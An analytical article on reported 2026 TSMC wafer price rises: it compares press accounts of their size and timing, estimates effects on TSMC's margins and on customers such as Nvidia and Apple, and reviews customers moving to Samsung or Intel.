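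The size of the increase was less certain. Culpium had heard conflicting figures, which "seem to fall in the 5% to 10% range", and took this as a sign that the rise varied by client, node and type of chip. A few 3nm customers could therefore have been paying 15% more, but that would be more than Culpium thought typical.

TSMC could have earned the same extra revenue from a smaller price rise by applying it to more nodes. In the first quarter of 2026, 3nm brought in 25% of wafer revenue, and all advanced nodes, including 3nm, brought in 75%. A 5% rise on all advanced nodes would therefore bring in as much extra revenue as a 15% rise on 3nm alone.

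Some TSMC clients also expected higher prices on older processes, according to Culpium, and they seem to have been right. In mid-July, TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026) cited reports from several Taiwanese outlets that chip designers had received notices from TSMC.

Nikkei Asia, a Japanese business publication, followed on 21 July with the most detailed account. Multiple sources told it that TSMC would raise its base prices by 5% to 10% from the start of 2027, depending on the customer and the product. Prices for mature nodes such as 28nm would rise by as much as 10%. According to Reuters, which summarised the article, TSMC's talks with customers began in June and ended in July.

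Nikkei and Culpium agree on the size of the rise for advanced nodes but not on when it starts. Tom's Hardware said TSMC was waiting until 2027 so that clients could adjust their own prices first. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Plans Up to 10% Price Hikes in 2027* (2026) called this a delay. If TSMC did postpone an increase, the May report's sources may have described a real plan for late 2026 that TSMC later dropped.

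That would not explain why some of Culpium's sources said the new prices had already taken effect. The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is that TSMC raised prices for some customers in mid-2026 and left the general increase until January. But neither outlet reported this, and one of them may have the date wrong.

### How 5% to 10% became "up to 25%"

Nikkei also reported a premium of 10% to 15% on some high-performance computing orders, the category that includes AI chips. TSMC would charge it only on wafers beyond a customer's original commitment. Tom's Hardware added the highest premium, 15%, to the highest base increase, 10%, and put "up to 25%" in its headline. If TSMC applies the premium to the new base price instead of the old one, the total increase is 26.5%.

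Few customers would pay that much more on their whole order. Suppose an AI company commits to 100,000 wafers, later asks for 120,000, and faces the highest rates. The first 100,000 cost 10% more and the other 20,000 cost 25% more, so the average increase is 12.5%. At the lowest rates, the average increase is 6.7%. Even at the highest rates, a company that doubled its order would pay 17.5% more per wafer on average.

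The premium still matters because AI companies keep raising their orders. It also gives them a reason to commit to more wafers in advance, which would shift some of the risk of a downturn from TSMC to them. If a company commits to 120,000 wafers to avoid the premium but then needs only 100,000, it has to deal with the excess instead of TSMC.

### September to November: smaller and larger figures

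At the end of August, 董 asked in a Wallstreetcn headline whether TSMC would follow Samsung and raise prices by 10% to 15% on all its processes. In September, DigiTimes reported a much lower figure, according to both 黃 (2026), in *台積電傳2027年再漲一波！晶圓代工最高喊漲6% 蘋果成本壓力升溫*, and 杨, in *台积电明年1月起上调晶圆代工价格3%至6%，订单能见度延伸至2030年*. Its supply chain sources said TSMC had settled on a rise of 3% to 6% from January 2027, with the largest increases on 2nm and 3nm, and would negotiate the prices of mature and specialised processes case by case.

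DigiTimes' account is hard to reconcile with Nikkei's. The lowest increase Nikkei reports for an advanced node is 5%, and the highest DigiTimes reports for any node is 6%, so the two agree only if almost every customer's increase is between those numbers. The DigiTimes figure may be an average that leaves out the customers with the largest increases.

DigiTimes also reports that the new prices apply to "wafer out", meaning wafers that leave the factory from January, whenever TSMC started them. An advanced wafer takes 14 to 20 weeks to make, so those finished on 1 January would have entered production between mid-August and late September. Some customers would have read about the increase when the first wafers it covered were already in production. If TSMC also applied any mid-2026 increase to finished wafers, it would show in the third-quarter accounts.

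The closest thing to support for the 15% came from the South Korean news site ddaily. On 2 October it reported that TSMC planned to raise the price of its most advanced wafers by 6% to 8% in the first quarter of 2027 because of manufacturing and electricity costs. This would be on top of a 10% to 20% rise that TSMC had already decided on. 金融界's *再涨价！消息称台积电先进晶圆价格2027Q1拟计划再上调6%~8%* (2026), which passed on the claim from another Chinese site, doesn't say when the earlier rise would begin or which nodes it covers. The 10% to 20% figure could equally be new information from ddaily's sources or a summary of what other newspapers had printed since May.

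Later that month, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a TrendForce item, based on supply chain sources and local media, that TSMC was considering raising the price of CoWoS packaging by up to 20%. This would affect the same AI companies, but it has no bearing on whether 3nm wafers became more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that packaging a B200 costs $1,100, so a 20% increase would add $220.

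The largest rises were reported in November. In *晶圓代工明年再漲價 漲幅最高逾2成*, 黃 (2026) wrote that chip designers had received notices of foundry price rises of between 10% and more than 20% in 2027, and noted that this was well above Nikkei's range. TechSpot's coverage of the same notices linked to an article in Commercial Times, the newspaper behind the May report.

The notices came from several foundries. The designers said TSMC was among those raising prices, but the reports don't show which part of the range applied to TSMC, let alone to 3nm. According to TechSpot, TrendForce's analysts forecast foundry price rises of 5% to 20% for 2027, with the sharpest on 8-inch wafers. TSMC makes 3nm chips on 12-inch wafers, so the 20% rises probably apply mostly to older products. A 10% rise in a TSMC customer's notice would be consistent with both the November report and Nikkei's.

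The designers also complained that this was their second cost increase within two quarters. 黃 attributed the first round to packaging companies and "some" foundries, so the complaint doesn't show that TSMC raised prices in mid-2026. Tom's Hardware had named two foundries that were already charging more by July, Vanguard and UMC.

### How the May claim compares

| Origin | What would cost more | Reported rise | From |
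|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Times, May | 3nm wafers | Up to 15%, then 5–10% | Second half of 2026, then 2027 |
| Culpium, June | 7nm and all later nodes | Apparently 5–10% | Partly in force by June |
| Nikkei Asia, July | 7nm and all later nodes | 5–10%, plus 10–15% on extra high-performance orders | Start of 2027 |
| DigiTimes, September | Wafers generally, with 2nm and 3nm rising most | 3–6% | January 2027 |
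| ddaily, October | Most advanced wafers | 6–8%, on top of 10–20% | First quarter of 2027 |
| Commercial Times, November | Wafers from several foundries | 10% to more than 20% | First quarter of 2027 |

Later reports support the May claim about 2027. Nikkei gave the same range two months later. It was probably not just repeating Commercial Times, because its article included details that the May report lacked, such as the dates of the talks and the premium on extra orders. The figures from DigiTimes and ddaily overlap with the range. TrendForce also cited a J.P. Morgan forecast of 8% to 10% for advanced nodes, but the bank may have relied on the same press reports.

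The match is less impressive as a prediction. According to Nikkei, TSMC began talks with customers only in June, so nobody could have known the result in May. Newspapers had also been reporting since 2025 that TSMC would raise prices every January, and the widest range they gave was 3% to 10%. Someone with no inside knowledge could have guessed 5% to 10% for 2027.

The evidence for the other half of the claim, a 15% rise in late 2026, is much weaker. Culpium supports a rise in that period but suggests a smaller one. Nikkei puts the general rise in 2027, and ddaily reports a rise of 10% to 20% without giving a date. That leaves only Commercial Times and the outlets that repeated it to support a 15% rise in late 2026.

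The 15% might nevertheless be close to the total increase for some customers. If a customer's price rose by 5% to 10% in mid-2026, as Culpium reported, and by another 5% to 10% in January, as Nikkei reported, it would be 10% to 21% higher after both steps. That assumes the two outlets were describing separate increases; if they were describing the same one, the total is 5% to 10%.

### What a price rise does to the gross margin

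A higher price brings in more revenue without making a wafer more expensive to produce, so it ought to show in TSMC's gross margin. The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let m be the gross margin before the rise, as a fraction of revenue. For every dollar of revenue, TSMC then has production costs of 1 − m. If higher prices increase total revenue by a fraction p and costs stay the same, those costs are now spread over 1 + p dollars:

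new margin = 1 − (1 − m) / (1 + p)

In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's gross margin was 67.7%, and 3nm accounted for about a quarter of total revenue. A 15% price rise on all 3nm wafers would raise TSMC's average price by 3.8% and its gross margin by 1.2 percentage points, to 68.9%.

| Price rise, applied to the second quarter of 2026 | Rise in total revenue | Gain in gross margin |
|---|---|---|
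| 5% on 3nm only | 1.3% | 0.4 points |
| 15% on 3nm only | 3.8% | 1.2 points |
| 5% on all advanced nodes | 3.3% | 1.0 points |
| 10% on all advanced nodes | 6.5% | 2.0 points |

The second and third rows are nearly the same, so the margin can't be used to tell the May report's claim from the low end of Culpium's. Both gains are also smaller than the 3 to 4 percentage points that TSMC expected to lose in the second half of the year as it increased 2nm production, so it could have imposed the full 15% rise and still reported a lower margin.

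Culpium's inputs, a 5% rise on about $70 billion of sales, give p = 2.2% for the full year. With that value, the formula gives a margin increase of about 0.7 percentage points, while Culpium expected at least 2.

TSMC would have had to raise prices on that $70 billion of sales by an average of about 14% to add 2 points to its full-year margin. TSMC's revenue has since exceeded Culpium's assumption, but this hardly changes the 14% figure, because the sales affected by the rise grew along with the total.

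### What TSMC reported in October

TSMC's third-quarter revenue was $46.72 billion, 16% more than in the second quarter and above its July forecast of $44.6 billion to $45.8 billion. Net profit rose 68.7% from a year earlier to NT$763 billion. The 3nm node accounted for 33% of wafer revenue, the largest share, followed by 5nm with 28%, 7nm with 10% and 2nm with 8%, according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대*.

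TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points to 66.4%, which Focus Taiwan attributed to the larger share of 2nm chips. If 2nm lowered the margin by the expected 3 to 4 points, something else must have raised it by 1.7 to 2.7 points. The US dollar rose from about NT$31.6 to NT$32.0, which explains at most 0.4 points. The remainder is large enough to include the effect of a 15% rise in 3nm prices.

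It could also contain no price rise. TSMC stressed that its cost cuts were working, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／毛利率稀釋 黃仁昭說明*, and fuller factories would also have helped. 2nm may not have lowered gross margin by the full 3 to 4 percentage points so early, since TSMC's forecast covered the whole second half and 2nm output was still growing.

The higher-than-expected revenue is not a sign of a price rise either, because TSMC knew its own prices when it made the July forecast and would have included any increase already agreed with customers. Revenue was 3.4% above the middle of the forecast range. If higher prices had been the only cause, the formula gives a margin about 1.1 points above 66%, the middle of the margin forecast. The actual margin was 0.4 points above, so TSMC probably sold more wafers than it had expected.

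Revenue from 3nm alone grew by about 28%, from $10.1 billion to $13.0 billion. If every 3nm customer had paid 15% more from the start of the quarter, shipments would have grown by only about 12%. Reported 3nm capacity had grown by 23–35% in the first half of the year, and many of the additional wafers would have reached customers in the third quarter. This is only weak evidence against an immediate 15% rise for everyone, because the capacity figures come from newspapers. It isn't evidence against a rise that affected only a few customers or only newly started wafers.

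TSMC forecast fourth-quarter revenue of $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*) and a gross margin of 65% to 67%. A price increase on wafers started from July onwards would mostly appear in that quarter. Analysts had expected revenue of $50.35 billion and a margin of 66.1%, according to 张. The midpoint of TSMC's revenue range was 6% higher than they expected, but the midpoint of its margin range was almost exactly what they expected. If prices alone had added that 6%, the margin would have been almost 2 points higher. More wafers and a larger share of expensive nodes are a better explanation, although the growth of 2nm could be hiding some of the effect of higher prices.

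TSMC announced no price increase for any node on its October call. 三立新聞網 reported that Wei made his remark about flexible pricing while discussing the cost of 2nm and the factories abroad. The remark suggests TSMC was willing to use prices to protect its margin, but it is not evidence that TSMC had already done so.

### Why the average price per wafer doesn't settle it

TSMC's revenue per wafer can be calculated from published numbers alone, but a rise in it would not necessarily mean that TSMC had raised its prices. In the second quarter, TSMC shipped about 4.34 million wafers for $34 billion, an average of roughly $7,800 per wafer.

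But the average price per wafer also rises when customers buy more of the expensive wafers. Suppose 12 of every 100 wafers are 3nm wafers at $20,000 and the other 88 cost $6,000 on average, which is close to TSMC's position in that quarter. The average price is $7,680. A 15% rise on 3nm adds $3,000 to each of the 12 wafers and increases the average to $8,040. The average would also reach $8,040 with no price changes if the number of 3nm wafers in every 100 rose from 12 to between 14 and 15.

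A change of this kind took place in the third quarter, when revenue from 2nm rose from about $1 billion to $3.2 billion. At the rumoured price of $30,000 a wafer, that is about 34,000 wafers rising to 105,000. If total shipments stayed about the same, the extra 2nm wafers alone would have raised the average by roughly $360, as much as the 15% rise in the example. The 3nm share of revenue also grew.

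Looking only at 3nm removes the effect of the other nodes, but TSMC doesn't publish the number of 3nm wafers. Even if it did, the average 3nm price can rise while TSMC's base prices stay the same, if a customer switches from N3E to N3P or orders more than it committed to.

Price rises will become harder to identify in TSMC's accounts in 2027, when its second Arizona factory starts making 3nm wafers. If TSMC charges more for wafers made there, the average price of a 3nm wafer will rise as Arizona's share of output grows, even if TSMC charges the same as before in Tainan.

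## Who ends up paying, and does it slow the building of AI data centres?

A 15% rise on every 3nm wafer would cost TSMC's customers about $6 billion a year. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest up to $740 billion in 2026, so the increase would hardly slow the building of AI data centres. Phone makers and small chip designers are less able to absorb higher costs.

### What decides who pays

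TSMC's customers receive the higher bill first. They can charge their own customers more, accept a lower profit or order fewer wafers.

If a company leaves its own prices unchanged, its loss depends on how much of its revenue it spends on wafers:

fall in gross margin = share of revenue spent on wafers × rise in the wafer price

If wafer prices rise 15%, a company that spends 10% of its revenue on wafers loses 1.5 percentage points of margin, and one that spends 30% loses 4.5 points. The loss matters more if the company's margin was already low.

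The company can charge more easily when its customers have few alternatives. A cloud provider with an empty data centre will probably pay the higher price, while someone with a working phone can keep it for another year. Raising prices is also easier if competitors face the same increase, because then none of them can easily undercut the others.

If a shortage lets Nvidia sell every GPU it makes, however, the most it can charge depends on what buyers will pay, and more expensive wafers don't change that. If Nvidia already charged the maximum, the whole increase would come out of its profit, but it seems to charge less. Nvidia told analysts in November 2026 that it sells at uniform prices and gives priority to customers whose sites and funding are ready, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (刘, 2026), a Chinese summary and translation of the call. It therefore has room to pass on a cost increase, and customers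 may accept higher costs as a reason for higher prices.

### Nvidia and the cloud providers

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter to 25 October 2026. It expects 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate* attributed the expected decline to memory prices. Nvidia expects the margin to recover to 72–73% in fiscal 2028, the year ending in January 2028, as its prices adjust, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027*.

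These forecasts suggest how Nvidia shares a cost increase with its customers. At a 75% margin, a product that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. If the cost rises to $28.50 and the price stays the same, the margin falls to 71.5%. If Nvidia then raises the price by the same $3.50, the margin recovers to about 72.5%, the middle of its forecast for fiscal 2028.

So Nvidia may be planning to absorb the higher memory cost for a few months and then pass all of it on without adding its usual profit. A different product mix could produce the same margins, but *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) also reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for fiscal 2028.

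If Nvidia treats wafers the same way, its customers will eventually pay the whole increase, which is at most about $470 on a $55,000 Rubin GPU. If Nvidia raised its prices enough to keep a 75% margin, every extra dollar of cost would add $4 to the price, so the $470 would become $1,880, or 3.4% of the GPU's price.

Nvidia could also afford to absorb the increase. A CNBC estimate relayed by TrendForce put Nvidia at 22% of TSMC's revenue in 2026, or about $33 billion. TSMC has since grown faster than that estimate assumed, so 22% would now be nearer $39 billion. Nvidia's revenue for the year to January 2027 should be about $424 billion, based on its forecast for the last quarter and the earlier figures in NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*. It therefore spends about 9% of its revenue at TSMC. Even a 15% rise on everything it buys there, including packaging and older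 nodes, would lower its gross margin by only 1.4 percentage points.

Google and Amazon pay for the wafers in their custom chips themselves or through a design partner such as Broadcom, so there is no chip seller with a 75% margin between them and TSMC. Based on SemiAnalysis's estimate of wafer use, a 15% price rise adds about $220 to the cost of each Google TPU v7. Both companies can try to recover the extra cost from customers who rent their computing.

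### Phones and PCs

The best-known estimate for a phone is that Apple will pay $10 to $20 more for each A20 Pro, its new flagship processor. TrendForce took the figure from the Chinese site MyDrivers. It includes the cost of Apple's move from 3nm to 2nm as well as TSMC's price rises, so it is of little use for estimating the effect of a 3nm increase alone.

The move to 2nm probably accounts for most of the increase. Assuming a 100 mm² chip and no losses to defects, moving from a $20,000 3nm wafer to a $30,000 2nm wafer adds about $16 per chip, and a 5% to 10% rise on the new price adds another $2 to $5. If 2nm costs only 10% to 20% more than 3nm, as other rumours suggested, the two changes together add $5 to $10.

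MyDrivers also suggested that TSMC might class the A20 Pro as a high-performance computing chip and charge the premium reported for that category. This seems unlikely because TSMC reports smartphone chips separately, and the premium applies only to orders beyond a customer's commitment, which Apple can set years ahead.

Apple said its prices would rise, but it blamed the cost of memory and storage chips, which AI companies were buying in huge quantities. In an interview published on 17 June, Tim Cook, then its chief executive, told the Wall Street Journal that "price increases are unavoidable", according to ABC News' *Tim Cook says prices of Apple devices will jump* (2026). He said Apple had been trying to shield its customers but that this had become unsustainable.

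Culpium quoted the same words from Cook right after saying that TSMC's clients could pass its price rise on to their own customers, so a reader could easily conclude that he was talking about TSMC. His remark shows that Apple passes on a large cost increase after absorbing it for a while, but it isn't evidence that more expensive wafers raised iPhone prices.

The research firm TechInsights expected Apple's next Pro phone to cost over $200 more, at around $1,299, according to ABC News. A 15% rise in the price of a 3nm wafer adds about $5 to the cost of a phone processor, at most 2.5% of the expected increase in the phone's price.

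Many phone and PC makers are in a weaker position than Apple. Shawn Kim of Morgan Stanley said in June that memory prices had risen more than sixfold in a year. AI and cloud companies could pay in advance and sign long contracts, while phone and PC makers competed for what was left. He expected a memory shortfall in 2027 equivalent to 134 million phones, or 12%, and 58 million PCs, or 15%. He said companies might have to raise prices, offer lower specifications, delay products or accept lower profits.

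An extra $5 is small compared with those problems, but it comes when buyers already face higher prices. Phone makers have little power to resist the increase, because if they buy fewer wafers, TSMC can sell the rest to AI companies.

### Smaller chip designers

Small chip designers in Taiwan could lose 4 to 5 percentage points of gross margin if they can't pass on the 2027 foundry price rises, according to TechSpot, which drew on Commercial Times. That is about three times what Nvidia would lose if TSMC raised all its prices by 15%.

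The difference comes from how much of their revenue they spend on wafers. By the formula above, a loss of 4 to 5 points from a 15% rise means that these designers spend 27% to 33% of their revenue on wafers. They were notified of rises of 10% to more than 20%, so the real share could be somewhat higher or lower.

This estimate isn't specific to 3nm, since the notices came from several foundries. Few small designers can afford to develop a 3nm chip, so most would not pay TSMC's 3nm prices directly.

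The designers expect the higher costs to affect their shipments around March or April 2027, and they want to agree new prices with their customers before then. That gives them a reason to emphasise the harm when they talk to a newspaper. But their claim is plausible, because cheap chips earn little profit to absorb higher wafer prices.

Low-end chips are reportedly the hardest to reprice. If customers refuse to share the cost, some firms are prepared to drop products or leave certain markets and use their wafers for more valuable chips, such as custom processors. Buyers of cheap electronics would then face both higher prices and a smaller choice of parts.

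However, many of their competitors face similar increases. Customers of Nexchip, a Chinese foundry, have already accepted higher prices for the first half of 2027. This should make it easier for everyone to charge more.

Firms that design chips for AI companies are better placed. GUC and Alchip, two Taiwanese designers of custom chips, have full project pipelines. Alchip expects growth in 2027 from a 3nm AI accelerator and from a new American customer whose project should bring in about $1 billion that year. Getting enough wafers probably matters more to Alchip than paying a few percent more for them.

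### The total bill

TSMC's 3nm revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 came to about $41 billion at an annual rate. A 15% price rise on all 3nm sales would cost customers about $6.2 billion a year.

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) lists capital spending plans for 2026 of $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. Together they spend $6.2 billion roughly every three days.

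| Yearly cost of a 15% rise | Amount | Share of $740 billion |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips only, at 60% of 3nm output | $3.7 billion | 0.5% |
| All 3nm wafers | $6.2 billion | 0.8% |
| All 3nm wafers, at the third-quarter rate of sales | $7.8 billion | 1.1% |
| AI chips only, if every seller keeps a 75% margin | $15 billion | 2.0% |

The last row is an extreme case, because Google and Amazon don't pay Nvidia's margin on their own chips. All the percentages are also slightly too high, because these four companies share the increase with other buyers of AI chips. But the $740 billion includes land and buildings, so the increase is a larger share of what the four companies spend on chips alone.

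### Why the number of wafers limits AI more than their price

An AI company loses far more when it can't get a wafer than when it pays more for one. According to SemiAnalysis's figures, a wafer yields about six Rubin GPUs, which sell for roughly $340,000 in total, and Nvidia keeps about $220,000 of that after the cost of parts. A 15% rise in the wafer price would reduce that $220,000 by $3,000.

The price rise therefore costs Nvidia $300,000 for every 100 wafers, about as much as it would lose if TSMC delivered one or two fewer. In July, analysts guessed that demand for advanced wafers exceeded supply by 30% to 50%. A shortage of that size would be a much bigger problem for Nvidia than the price rise.

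In August Nvidia forecast growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028 and said that supply was the limit, according to Morningstar. TIKR, an investment research site, reported that customer demand pointed to growth of 100%. In November Nvidia raised its forecast to 75%, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and interim chief executive, said additional support from suppliers was one reason, according to 刘.

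Five percentage points of growth are worth about $21 billion in sales, more than three times the yearly cost of a 15% price rise on all 3nm wafers. The gap between 75% and 100% growth is worth over $100 billion, although some of that demand may be duplicate orders. Nvidia also needs memory and packaging, so wafers are only part of the supply limit.

Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer. Higher component prices probably explain some of the increase, but its size suggests that Nvidia doesn't see high prices as its main problem.

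Companies that rent GPUs pay for the shortage itself, and the cloud providers that own the GPUs benefit. According to 刘, Nvidia told analysts that the rental price of its B300 had risen by more than 60% since launch, and that some customers were renewing contracts for Hopper GPUs, an older generation, at up to twice the original price. Neither chip uses 3nm, and a 15% rise in the wafer price would add only about 1% to the price of a GPU, so the rental increases come mainly from competition for scarce computing.

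Nvidia has an interest in showing that its chips hold their value, and the doubling may apply to only a few contracts. Even so, wafer costs can't explain rises this large. People who use AI models may not notice either effect, because Nvidia also said that the price of a token, the unit of text AI companies charge for, had fallen by nearly 60% since May.

### When costs could slow construction

The best argument against this conclusion is that many things besides wafers are getting more expensive. Morgan Stanley's estimates imply that the memory in a $7.8 million rack of Rubin GPUs costs about $1.6 million more than the memory in a rack of the previous generation. A company with a fixed budget could buy about 20% fewer racks than if memory costs had stayed the same, though part of the increase may pay for more memory per rack.

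A 15% rise in the wafer price adds at most $34,000 to the cost of the rack. If packaging a Rubin costs as much as packaging a B200, a 20% rise in the packaging price adds another $16,000. Together, the two increases come to 0.6% of the rack's price. Higher electricity prices would also make the rack more expensive to run. All these costs combined could slow construction, but most of the effect would come from the cost of memory.

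So far the largest buyers have behaved as if their budgets can grow. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that several banks, including Evercore and Bank of America, expect AI-related capital spending to reach $1 trillion in 2027. The July guess that demand exceeded supply by 30% to 50% also came after most of the rise in memory prices, so higher prices had not ended the shortage.

Finance is the greater risk. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each invested more cash than their operations generated, and they increasingly rely on borrowing. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because investors worried about this spending. If lenders and shareholders set a firm limit on it, every increase in cost would reduce the number of accelerators these companies could buy.

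Spending would have to fall a lot before TSMC had 3nm wafers to spare. If demand exceeds supply by 30% to 50%, demand must drop by 23% to 33% to match supply. Cutting the four large companies' spending by that share would take out $170 billion to $250 billion a year. A smaller cut would be enough if duplicate orders make up much of the excess.

Smaller cloud companies that rent out GPUs would probably feel tighter credit first, since they have no large advertising or software business to pay for their chips. Nvidia already accounts for customers' ability to raise money in its sales forecast, according to 刘, and its financial guarantees total $118 billion. If those customers lost their funding, Nvidia might have to honour some of the guarantees while still owing its suppliers for parts it had ordered.

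## Can customers take their orders elsewhere?

A company that responded to the May 2026 report by moving a 3nm chip to Samsung or Intel would probably get its first chips in 2028. By early December a few customers had signed with one of the two, but most of the reported moves were still talks or rumours. Switching to another TSMC process is easier, but its other processes are short of capacity too.

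### Why a move takes years

Chip designers first describe a chip's logic in code, which is much the same for any foundry. Software then turns the code into a layout that follows one foundry's design rules. The layout includes ready-made circuit blocks, such as memory and links to other chips, that engineers have tested on that foundry's process. A designer that changes foundry can keep most of the code but has to redo the layout and build or license new blocks.

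The designer then makes test chips, corrects faults and "tapes out" the chip, which means sending the final layout to the foundry. The foundry makes trial wafers, a stage called risk production, before increasing output.

An analyst on TSMC's July call asked about competition from Samsung and Intel. Wei replied that choosing a process and ramping it up takes about five years. Quoting a customer, he said it is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven", where a shopper who dislikes one brand can try the next store.

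Wei has an interest in making a move sound difficult, and his rivals' schedules are shorter. In June 2026 AMD was in talks with Samsung about producing CPUs in 2028, one and a half to two and a half years later, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Foundry Reportedly in Talks with AMD for 2028 CPU Production* (2026), which cites Nikkei. Intel expects customers to commit to its 14A process between mid-2026 and mid-2027, with volume production in 2029, according to Borecraft's blog post *Intel’s post-18A roadmap hangs on landing 14A foundry customers*. But Intel wants to look quick, and 14A has already slipped by a year.

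Two to three years is therefore a reasonable estimate for getting the first chips from a process that already exists or nearly does. Reaching high volume can take another year or two, so Wei's estimate of five years is believable for a customer that needs millions of chips. His estimate may also include the time needed to develop the process, as a similar estimate did earlier on the call.

A price rise alone would rarely justify the expense of moving a chip to another foundry. Suppose redoing a 3nm design costs $200 million. If the move saves $3,000 a wafer, the amount of the reported 15% increase, the customer must buy about 67,000 wafers to recover the money. That is enough for roughly 420,000 Rubin GPUs on SemiAnalysis's figures. The new foundry would also have to match TSMC's old price and yield.

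### Who has signed with a rival?

| Customer | Foundry and process | Status in early December 2026 | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Samsung, 2nm | Signed | $16.5 billion |
| Groq | Samsung | In production | Not public |
| Unnamed company | Intel, 18A-P | Signed | Not public |
| Microsoft | Intel, packaging only | Signed | Not public |
| Tesla, SpaceX and xAI | Intel, 14A, for Terafab | Intel has confirmed a partnership | Not public |
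| Apple | Intel, reportedly 18A-P | Reported preliminary deal | Rumoured 15–20 million chips a year |
| Qualcomm | Samsung, 2nm | Reported talks | None |
| AMD | Samsung | Reported talks | None |
| Google | Samsung and Intel | Reportedly considering Samsung; rumoured order at Intel | 3 million TPUs from Intel for 2028 |
| Amazon | Samsung | Reportedly considering it | None |

### Samsung

Samsung's contract with Tesla is worth $16.5 billion, according to *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026). That is about one month of TSMC's revenue. Samsung brought forward the start of production at its new plant in Taylor, Texas, to make Tesla's chips.

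Tesla remains a TSMC customer. Chiam and colleagues reported in March that TSMC and Samsung would both make its AI5 and AI6 chips. Samsung's version of AI5 taped out on a 2nm-class process several months after TSMC's (Shilov, 2026, *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*). The gap is so short that Tesla must have worked on the two versions at the same time. It has to pay for two layouts, but it can shift orders between the foundries much faster than a company with only a TSMC design could.

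Chiam and colleagues wrote that Samsung had also entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. This may refer to Groq, an AI chip designer that Nvidia backs, since Samsung already makes Groq's latest chips, according to SamMobile (2026). TSMC still makes Nvidia's main GPUs.

Samsung's deal with Qualcomm is much less certain than some headlines suggested. In June, TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* (2026) named Qualcomm in its headline as a new Samsung client. Three months later, according to Wang's *Samsung, Qualcomm deepen 2nm talks as pricing and yield hurdles persist* (2026), the two companies were still discussing 2nm production and had not settled price, yield or process changes.

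Yield is Samsung's main weakness. PhoneArena's older article *Samsung Foundry is on the ropes* put yield at 30% on Samsung's 3nm and 2nm processes, against 60–70% on TSMC's 2nm. A later blog post, Borecraft's *The three foundries (Intel, Samsung, TSMC) aren’t running the same race anymore*, put yield on Samsung's first 2nm process at around 50% when its Exynos 2600 phone chip launched. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* still mentioned "yield woes" in August 2026. Samsung does not publish these figures, and foundries can measure yield on different chips.

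If yields are 50% at Samsung and 65% at TSMC, a Samsung wafer would have to be 23% cheaper to give the same cost per working chip. If TSMC raised its price by 10% and Samsung did not, Samsung's wafer would need to be only 15% below TSMC's old price. The price rise would make Samsung more competitive, but raising Samsung's yield from 50% to 55% would help just as much.

Google moved its Tensor phone processor from Samsung to TSMC, according to PhoneArena. AMD decided against making GPUs on Samsung's 4nm process because of concerns about the process's stability, according to an earlier TrendForce report. AMD's new talks with Samsung may therefore end without an order.

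More large orders now depend on Samsung's Texas plant, including Tesla's AI5 deliveries and possible 2nm orders from Broadcom (Liang, 2026, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*). Lee (2026) reported on 2 December in *TSMC’s 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key* that Amazon and Google were also considering Samsung.

### Intel

Intel's most advanced process in production is 18A. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, announced on 18 November that the company had signed its first outside customer for the process. *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version that entered risk production in June. Intel has not named the customer.

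Tan put the yield of 18A at 70%, which would be a large improvement, but did not say how Intel measured it. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), the yield was low and unpredictable in early 2025, and a year later Intel still acknowledged that the process varied too much.

Tan had hoped for volume commitments in the second half of 2026, according to Fintool (2026). The November contract came within that period, but it may be small. Intel gave neither a volume nor a production date, so outsiders cannot estimate the revenue (박, 2026, *인텔, 18A-P 첫 외부 고객 확보…파운드리 재건 신호탄?*).

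Apple would be a more important customer for Intel. In June, President Trump wrote on social media that Apple had agreed to build chips with Intel, but neither company confirmed it (James, 2026, *Trump says Apple has agreed to 'build' chips with Intel*). In July, *The Trump administration may have pushed Apple to make a chip-making deal* (Sellers, 2026) described a preliminary agreement for Intel to make Apple's basic M-series processors in the United States.

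That agreement would be poor evidence that TSMC's prices are driving customers away. Apple's plan followed pressure from the White House during talks about chip tariffs, according to iClarified's *Apple's Plan to Use Intel for Chip Production Came After White House* (2026). The US government also has a financial interest in Intel. It acquired 9.9% of the company in August 2025 in exchange for subsidies, and Trump valued the stake at $60 billion in his post about Apple, according to CBS News' *Intel shares leap after Trump says it's working with Apple*.

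The Apple order would do little to relieve the shortage at TSMC. TweakTown's *Intel's 18A-P process node is now in risk production* reported a rumour that it would cover 15 to 20 million M7 chips a year. If each chip measures 150 mm², about 416 fit on a wafer, so the order would take 36,000 to 48,000 wafers a year, before allowing for defects. TSMC can reportedly make about that many 3nm wafers in a week.

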